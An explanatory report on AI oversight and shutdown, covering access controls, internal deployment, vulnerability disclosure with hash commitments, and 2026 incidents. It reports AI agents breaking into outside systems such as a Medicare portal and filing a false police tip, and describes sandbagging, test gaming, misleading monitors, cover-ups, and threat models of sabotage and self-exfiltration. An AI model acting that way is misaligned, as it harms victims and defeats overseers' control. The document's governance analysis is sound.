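# Hidden AI capabilities and flaws: who may inspect, change or shut down a powerful system

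## Who controls an AI system, and what outsiders cannot see

An AI system in public use consists of a trained model and the application, written instructions, automated checks, network connection and data centre that deliver its answers. Several organisations usually own these parts. Each can restrict or stop some of what the system does, but sees only part of how it works. The question of who may inspect, change or switch off such a system became practical in 2026, when the US government ordered a commercial model offline, and members of Congress and California's governor proposed plans for emergency shutdowns.

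A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The *controlling party* is the company or agency that holds the weights or runs the model, and so decides who may use, inspect or change it. An *outside party* does not control the system but is affected by it or has the job of checking it. Regulators, auditors, customers, researchers and the victims of an attack are all outside parties.

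### One request, from the application to the data centre

A bank might offer its customers a chatbot built on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a similar customer-service chatbot to show how control is divided. One organisation supplies the model, another may host it, developers at the company offering the chatbot add their own guardrails and company knowledge, and the customer influences the output through what they type.

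The bank controls the application. It decides whether the chatbot may only look up balances or may also send payments, and it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the customer's words. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an order of precedence in which the model developer's instructions come first, those of the deployer (here the bank) second and the user's last. A customer who gets an odd answer cannot easily tell which party's instructions produced it.

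The application sends the request to the provider's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests and receives answers. The bank pays for this access, and the provider can withdraw it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, with 12 November as the proposed end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI extended the deadline and then dropped the plan on 2 December under a new agreement with stronger protections, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Cursor's users had no say in either decision. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an application built around one model's quirks may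 also be expensive to move to another.

Anthropic runs automated checks, known as classifiers, on every user request to Fable 5, according to one of its help pages. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, lists the categories they look for, including cyber harm, biological harm and help with building competing AI models. When a classifier flags a request, the bank's software receives a refusal, usually with a category label, or an answer from a different Claude model if the bank has set up that option. The response names the model that answered. Harmless work can also trigger the checks, so a bank employee with a legitimate question about malware might get a refusal. The bank can choose substitute models from a permitted list, but Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and category.

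The request reaches the model itself only after this step, and the model may still refuse it. Anthropic distinguishes such a refusal from a classifier block. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the system's behaviour, because the company can adjust a classifier without changing the model's weights, while the model's tendency to refuse comes largely from training.

The company that develops a model often does not own the chips it runs on. Anthropic says Claude runs on hardware from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic also agreed in May 2026 to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and also sells Grok, a rival to Claude. The bank's customer could therefore be getting an answer from a machine in a building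 owned by one of Anthropic's competitors.

Companies that rent out computing power know who their customers are and roughly how much they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that these companies are useful intermediaries for regulators because they have this information, there are few of them, and each serves several AI firms. They are less able to judge what a model is doing. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that whoever hosts a model processes usage data, but that users and application developers often expect the host not to examine it.

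The bank knows best how it uses the chatbot, and therefore how much harm a failure would do, but it may not know about failure modes the developer has already found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this that no single actor has a complete picture of the supply chain or controls all of it. Even identifying the participants is hard. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they caution that such documents leave out private deals.

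### Weights, access and the steps short of shutdown

All of this describes *hosted access*, in which the weights stay on servers that the provider runs or rents and customers only send requests. The provider can watch use, change the safeguards overnight or close the service. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. That copy runs without the classifiers on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot recall it. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the government report behind California's shutdown proposal acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. If someone stole a closed model's weights, its developer would lose control of the copies in much the same way.

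An *access control* is any rule or mechanism that decides who may use a model or one of its capabilities. A company can apply very different controls to the same underlying model. Staff at AI companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, while customers get a version trained to refuse some requests (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Internal versions may also have permission to read the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders who test the public product therefore learn little about the version that employees use.

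A provider can restrict a model without turning it off by throttling it (capping how fast or how much it runs), suspending particular users, or disabling one capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require certain developers to support throttling, suspension and shutdown, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) says only the developer can restrict selected features of a frontier model, but a computing provider may also be able to remove the model from use altogether. Without the developer's cooperation, a government is therefore mostly limited to less selective measures.

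Full shutdown can be easy for a company that runs its own servers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, *Scientific American*, September 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says of the local case, "You literally unplug a cable." He calls shutdown on a global scale almost impossible.

### CSET's scheme for an emergency stop

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), which organises these options by *intervention level*. A level is a place in the system where someone can interrupt it, and the levels run from chips and buildings up to the software and network connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. The owner need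 not be the developer. In the bank's case it might be Anthropic, a cloud company, a network operator or the bank.

Every level also allows narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre's owner can cut off a single chip or the entire site. Broad actions do more collateral damage, and the right breadth in an emergency depends on what has gone wrong. The CSET piece suggests responding to a criminal who misuses a commercial model by blocking the person's network address, restricting API access, disconnecting chips, or blocking the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. An AI agent that has escaped a test environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among those who control them.

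Disconnecting one chip affects little equipment, but it does not target a dangerous capability, and other chips may keep serving the same model. An official would need Anthropic's cooperation to stop Claude from writing malware while keeping a bank's Claude-based chatbot running.

Feldgoise and colleagues then list what anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to establish:

- Where does the incident originate?
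- Which mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, would halt it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that mechanism, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone evaluate the intervention and verify that it worked?

Verifying that a shutdown has worked is harder than it looks. Stopping an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system may not cancel the payment, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that an emergency control may have to cut network access and the links between agents and the machines running their models, because halting the agent's own processes may not be enough. Someone has to know what the agent could reach, and that is usually the company that deployed it.

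### What can stay hidden

The controlling party may keep four different kinds of thing to itself, and outsiders' chances of finding out are not the same for each.

A *capability* is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Outsiders can test for it if they have access to the right version. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or ordinary software that someone could use to cause harm. One common kind is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and any persistent user may find one. An *incident* is an event that has already happened, and a victim often has evidence of it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity tests.

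The *existence* of a model is the hardest of the four for outsiders to discover. Kwon and Casper stress that internal use does not produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that follow a public release. Regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

*Concealment* means withholding or misstating any of this from a party with a claim to know. Companies are the most obvious parties to suspect of it, and Fable 5 is a clear example. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it had set it to give less effective help with requests about developing frontier AI models, in a way "not visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it then decided to make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had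 disclosed the practice in the system card, the document it publishes about a new model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, which was one detail among 319 pages, according to Willison (2026). A researcher who had read every page would have known that such limits existed, but could not have told whether one had caused a particular poor answer. Anthropic's documentation now lists this kind of request among the labelled refusals.

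Governments also conceal information about AI systems, sometimes including systems they control themselves. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses Ashley Deeks's account of AI in national security, where official secrecy surrounds a technology that is already opaque. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that secrecy reduces the number of people who work on a policy, which can make the policy worse and help officials hide missteps afterwards.

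The third possibility is concealment by the model. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test, which a developer can arrange or the model can do without anyone's instruction. In the second case, the company may know as little about it as its regulator does.

To outsiders, a developer that doesn't know about a model's ability can look the same as one that is hiding it. A test shows only the abilities brought out by *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Better prompts, better tools or more attempts may reveal an ability that the first testers missed. If a model does something in October that its developer ruled out in June, the developer may have hidden the result, tested badly, or tested well by the standards of June. Outsiders cannot tell which from the October result alone. They might be able to tell from dated test records, but the developer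 holds those.

### Two problems and five questions

The company best able to act on a flaw in an AI system often has reasons not to disclose it. Vermeer, in Hall's article, doubts that companies would use even a trivially simple kill switch, because shutting a system down would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position. Admitting to a flaw can likewise lose them customers or draw new attention from regulators. Silence is sometimes defensible, since publishing an unrepaired vulnerability also informs attackers, but outsiders who cannot see the flaw cannot judge whether the silence is justified. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting problem as circular, because oversight requires information that regulators can compel only through oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes regular disclosure of the capabilities, usage,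 safety mitigations and governance of internal models. That would help, though regulators would still need a way to check the reports.

Giving power to outsiders creates a different problem, because they may lack the knowledge to use it well or may abuse it. The order against Fable 5 raised both worries. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, notes that the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak behind the order was, that no independent technical standard or process existed, and that there was open political antagonism towards the company. Even officials acting in good faith may have to decide in an emergency before they have all the information, and a lawful order can still fail when they try to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could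 not swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system.

Which of the two problems dominates varies from case to case, and five questions help to tell:

1. Who knew of the capability, flaw, incident or model, and was anyone in a position to know who failed to look?
2. Whom did they tell, and when? A notice that arrives after the damage serves a different purpose from one that arrives before it.
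3. Who could check the account independently, and with what access?
4. Who could change or stop the system, as a matter of law and as a matter of technical fact?
5. What recourse did the other side have, whether that was a customer facing a silent restriction, a victim seeking an explanation, or a company facing a shutdown order it believed to be mistaken?

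## Models kept inside the company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plan to make the model generally available. Fortune (2026) had already made the model public on 26 March, when it reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic named the model and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. A spokesperson confirmed that "early access customers" were trying it. Anthropic's staff had it before any customer did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use inside the company for coding, generating data and other work that the model does largely on its own.

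In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the supporting tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they asked the model to write working attacks for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test setup left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the result does not show that these attacks would work on an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

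Anthropic therefore disclosed a good deal about what the model could do. It withheld the model itself from the public, the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found so far, and some passages of its risk assessment. The security experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* agreed that the capabilities mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims. Without access to the model, the experts could not test those claims themselves. Danger may not have been the only reason Anthropic restricted access. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

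### Access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which started with eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model for defence, by scanning their own code and open-source code for flaws and testing their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

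In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a few suppliers, but a small hospital then has to wait for its suppliers' patches and cannot run the model on its own systems. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which will absorb the Glasswing members.

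The early terms also restricted what members could say. For about the first five weeks, a member that found a flaw in a widely shared component had no general permission to warn other companies that used it. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that members had asked for the confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew. In May, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had dropped the requirement to keep findings inside the programme. Members could now share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, within the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes warning other companies that use a flawed component as the purpose of the change.

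### How a flaw reaches the people who can fix it

Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a software vulnerability tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it and publishes the details afterwards. Security researchers did this long before AI models could search for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is similar. Mythos Preview changed the number of reports.

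Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and ask the model to find a vulnerability. Different copies of the model start on different files, beginning with those most likely to contain bugs. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a weakness, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a demonstration of the attack. Another copy then filters out trivial findings. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

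People have to check the results. Anthropic sends many of them to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, rate its severity and write the report to the maintainer. It sends others directly, without that independent check, sometimes because the maintainer prefers it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, which covers several Claude models. On 2 November 2026 they stood as follows:

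| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without the outside firms' check (part of the 5,087) | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had patched roughly one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic therefore holds a list of several thousand reported and apparently unpatched flaws in software that other people run, which would be valuable to an attacker even without the model.

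Anthropic's current deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after the report. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or to the day a patch appears if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

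The company calls these timelines aims and reserves the right to depart from them. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck could count them because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings whose contents it has not yet revealed.

### Committing to a secret in advance

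Carlini and colleagues conceded that readers would struggle to verify claims about flaws they could not describe. They dealt with this partly through *cryptographic commitments*, which rely on a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and a change of one letter produces a completely different one. The April post used SHA-3, a public standard, with an output of 224 bits, or 56 printed characters. A commitment works like this:

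1. Anthropic writes up a flaw in a file *d* and computes its hash, H(*d*).
2. It publishes H(*d*) and keeps *d* private. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the contents.
3. Once the disclosure period ends, it publishes *d*.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the earlier string. If they match, Anthropic has not altered the file since it made the commitment, because finding a different file with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

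The ledger, which uses a longer version of SHA-3, held 7,349 of these hashes on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash is computed from a document with fields for the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. The company fixes the order of the fields and the spacing so that an outsider's computer will produce the same hash. If Anthropic first rated a bug as minor and later as critical, the original rating would still be in the hashed document.

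A hash does not show that the contents are true or important. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". Readers can find out what the files contain only when Anthropic opens them, and if it withdraws an entry before then, they see only the hash and a date. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or listed it. To prove when a commitment became public, an outsider would need an independently saved copy of the page.

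Developers could use the same method for capability tests by publishing the hash of a test report on the day they finish it. A regulator who later asked for the report could use the hash to check that it had not been changed. This would make it easier to distinguish developers that missed a capability from those that hid it, provided someone had the power to make them hand over the report.

### Models with no planned release

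By June, about 200 organisations had been promised access to Mythos Preview. Other models are used only within the company that trained them, where employees rely on them for real work, a practice called *internal deployment*. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, made an early case for regulating it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). Apollo worried that a company could use its best model to speed up its own AI research and lose control of the result before anyone outside noticed. It also worried that a company, or a small group within one, could gain enough power this way to escape ordinary checks. Its proposals included extending company safety policies to internal use, restricting which employees may use a model and for what, and sharing selected information with governments.

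Much of this was a forecast in 2025, but there are now concrete cases. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that employees used "heavily" and that it had no plan to release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 appeared more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, although the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Despite having full access to the model, Anthropic reported less confidence in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

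In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model the public cannot use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but the manuscripts do not show how the model behaves on other tasks or what OpenAI lets it do internally.

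In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. According to IBTimes UK (2026), the sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* lists two main concerns. One is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests and can teach it to game the tests and bypass guardrails. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning and give human monitors misleading explanations. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

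OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In these accounts, neither company denies that its staff have had trouble controlling unreleased models.

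The sources are anonymous, and the accounts include no test records, so outsiders cannot judge how often control failed or how badly. On-the-record statements describe similar problems in milder terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's April risk assessment had already reported that Mythos Preview was willing to act this way to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, covered up what they had done.

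### Which secrets the arguments justify

The case for secrecy is clearest for unpatched flaws, because attackers could use the information at once and most users could do little with it. A company should therefore keep the technical details from the public until the flaws are patched or the disclosure deadline passes, but it has to give them to the maintainer. This doesn't justify hiding the existence of the model that found the flaws, or roughly how good it is. Anthropic disclosed both in April while keeping nearly all the flaws secret.

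The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold a capability. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A criminal could do the same. This reason weakens as other developers catch up, and in June Anthropic expected many to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. One precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. OpenAI published the full model that November. The feared harms had not materialised, and The Decoder suggests that this was partly because alternatives had already become available.

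A company may also be able to withhold a dangerous ability and still release the model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners, though a US order suspended access to both three days later. Both share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. It set Fable 5's classifiers so broadly that they also blocked a good deal of harmless security work. The public could use the model for most other purposes, but only vetted partners had access to the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

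While a model is restricted, those with access gain an advantage. Glasswing's members include some of the richest technology companies in the world, and their defences improved first. Carlini and colleagues answer that publicly available models can already find many serious flaws, so other defenders don't need to wait. That helps with defence but does nothing about the advantage a developer gains by using a better model than its customers can buy. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raises the possibility that companies will routinely keep their best models for themselves.

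The risk of theft is a good reason to guard a model's weights closely, and to keep their location and protection secret, for as long as the model would be dangerous if stolen. Trade secrets can justify long silence about training methods. They are a weaker reason to withhold evidence of dangerous behaviour, but the company usually decides what to withhold. Anthropic removed text from its Mythos Preview assessment that it thought would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify publishing it. Its technical staff could read the full version. It promised the same access to some outside reviewers and said it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

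None of these arguments justifies withholding information from a government evaluator who can protect it. The evaluator can check a company's conclusions without publishing an unpatched flaw or a training method. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did a similar check of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including passages missing from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR raised no problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. But it wrote that, on the original report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low", though more evidence had appeared since. Sharing information with an evaluator does carry some risk, because each additional person with access could leak it, and an agency with poor security could make theft more likely.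 That is a reason to limit how many officials see the material and to control how they store it.

The strongest reason to tell a regulator about internal models is that much of the danger arises inside the company. The April assessment of Mythos Preview describes six ways the model could cause harm, all of which remain possible if the company withholds it from the public. They include sabotaging safety research, putting hidden weaknesses in the company's code, corrupting the training data for later models, and copying itself out of the company's control.

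Internal safeguards can also be weaker than public ones. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An incident in April 2026 went undetected at the company for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. Anthropic has since tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks and moving high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. An outside check might have found the gaps sooner.

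In June Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them "before broad release". That wording fits a model the company plans to release, but its meaning is less clear for one like Model 2, which employees already use heavily and which may never be released. Some state laws now require companies to report on internal use. Where no such requirement applies, the company decides whether to tell officials about a model.

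## Incidents that outsiders learned of late

When an AI system damages or enters someone else's computers, the owner may never notice. In October 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified at an Australian parliamentary inquiry into a break-in at a government website. He agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency could not repair the flaw or check its logs for other intruders until it knew about the breach.

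Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved *agents*, models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task on their own. The agents were usually in a company's internal tests or training, so the company held the record of what they had done. The table lists the main cases. The number after each plus sign is the number of days since the previous dated step, shown as a range where the companies, victims and press give only a month. A dash means they give no date for that step.

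| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August (+54 at most) | 10 September (+29 at least) | the victim is a government agency; prime minister's office 19 September (+9) | by 24 September (+5 at most) |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (+7) | — (Hugging Face had already found the attack) | — | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI (+1) |
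| German wiki (OpenAI) | from mid-May | — | — | — | early September by Reuters; 5 September by OpenAI (about +113) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April to July | — | — | — | 30 July (+91 to 120 from April) |
| A fourth outside system (Anthropic) | January | August (+182 to 242) | — | — | 9 September (+9 to 39) |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (+72) | 7 October (+9) | White House 9 October (+2) | 9 October |
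| US visa forms (Anthropic) | one in May, 19 in August | late September (+21 to 60 from August) | State Department 8 October (+8 to 17) | White House 9 October (+1) | 9 October |
| Google's test | May | — | — | — | September (+93 to 152) |

Outsiders may learn of an incident late because the company did not know about it, was still investigating it, or knew and kept quiet. The first two happened in the Medicare case, where the dates are unusually complete because the Australian government had to release its correspondence.

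### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, operated the portal. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct these events.

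OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, almost 83 days after the breach. The figure of 84 days uses the American date of the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public can report flaws. Researchers normally use such a channel to report weaknesses they have spotted, but OpenAI was reporting one that its own agent had already used. Staff at Services Australia found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent found the flaw and at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

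For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the incident. For at least 29 more days it knew and, by its own account, was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An investigation is a good reason to delay a full account of an incident, because early claims about its extent may be wrong, but a much weaker reason to delay the first warning. Services Australia needed to know which portal was affected to start its own checks, and OpenAI could have sent the rest later. Kwon agreed at the hearing on 6 October, saying it was "better to inform even with partial information".

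The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. The harm was small, as far as anyone has established. The portal held no individual patient or financial records, and the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Services Australia rated the incident "low impact". Its technical staff reviewed the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described, an independent check that many victims would struggle to carry out.

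The Australian government was also slow to pass on the news. The Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency, heard of the breach on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Garrett McDonald, head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, explained that the agency had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. An adviser to the minister suggested briefing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

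Officials also worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach before they did. McDonald wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything about the breach public without mutual consent. Secrecy protected the portal from other attackers while it was online, but there was much less reason for it once the portal was offline, although investigators may still have wanted time to look for related breaches. The story was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

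Services Australia had no obvious remedy. The government set up a taskforce to decide, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether existing law was suited to such cases. OpenAI apologised. Its agents turned out to have accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

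### Incidents the developers had missed

Agents attacked Hugging Face's site between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found out about the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI said it then followed a traditional security playbook, began working with Hugging Face at once and published the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carries the full statement. OpenAI responded quickly, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and a company under attack will usually look for the attacker. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved.

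The attack also led OpenAI to review its old records, and this is how it found the Medicare breach. By the October hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The review covered tests going back to November 2025 and about 50 petabytes of data, and it cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI searched the data with its own models, which ran on about 7,000 dedicated chips.

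Those numbers help explain why a company can miss something in its own files, but they don't entirely excuse it. OpenAI had given agents access to other people's websites on a scale its monitoring could not keep up with, and victims bore the risk of whatever the monitoring missed.

After a similar search, covering more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). An automatically generated summary from the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the breaches to between April and July. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside partner that helped run the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)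 explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when they were actually connected. The company added that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system in January, but Anthropic's initial review missed the batch of records that contained the incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The company found the case in August after a much wider search and published it on 9 September. That search covered 481 million transcripts, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Readers of the July disclosure could not have known about the fourth victim, and it seems that Anthropic could not have known either.

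Late in September Anthropic discovered more incidents, this time on public websites. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Business Standard reports that the model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it. Anthropic told the police that the model had been running in an automated test with randomly selected websites, and that the company had ended the test and added a further check to future ones.

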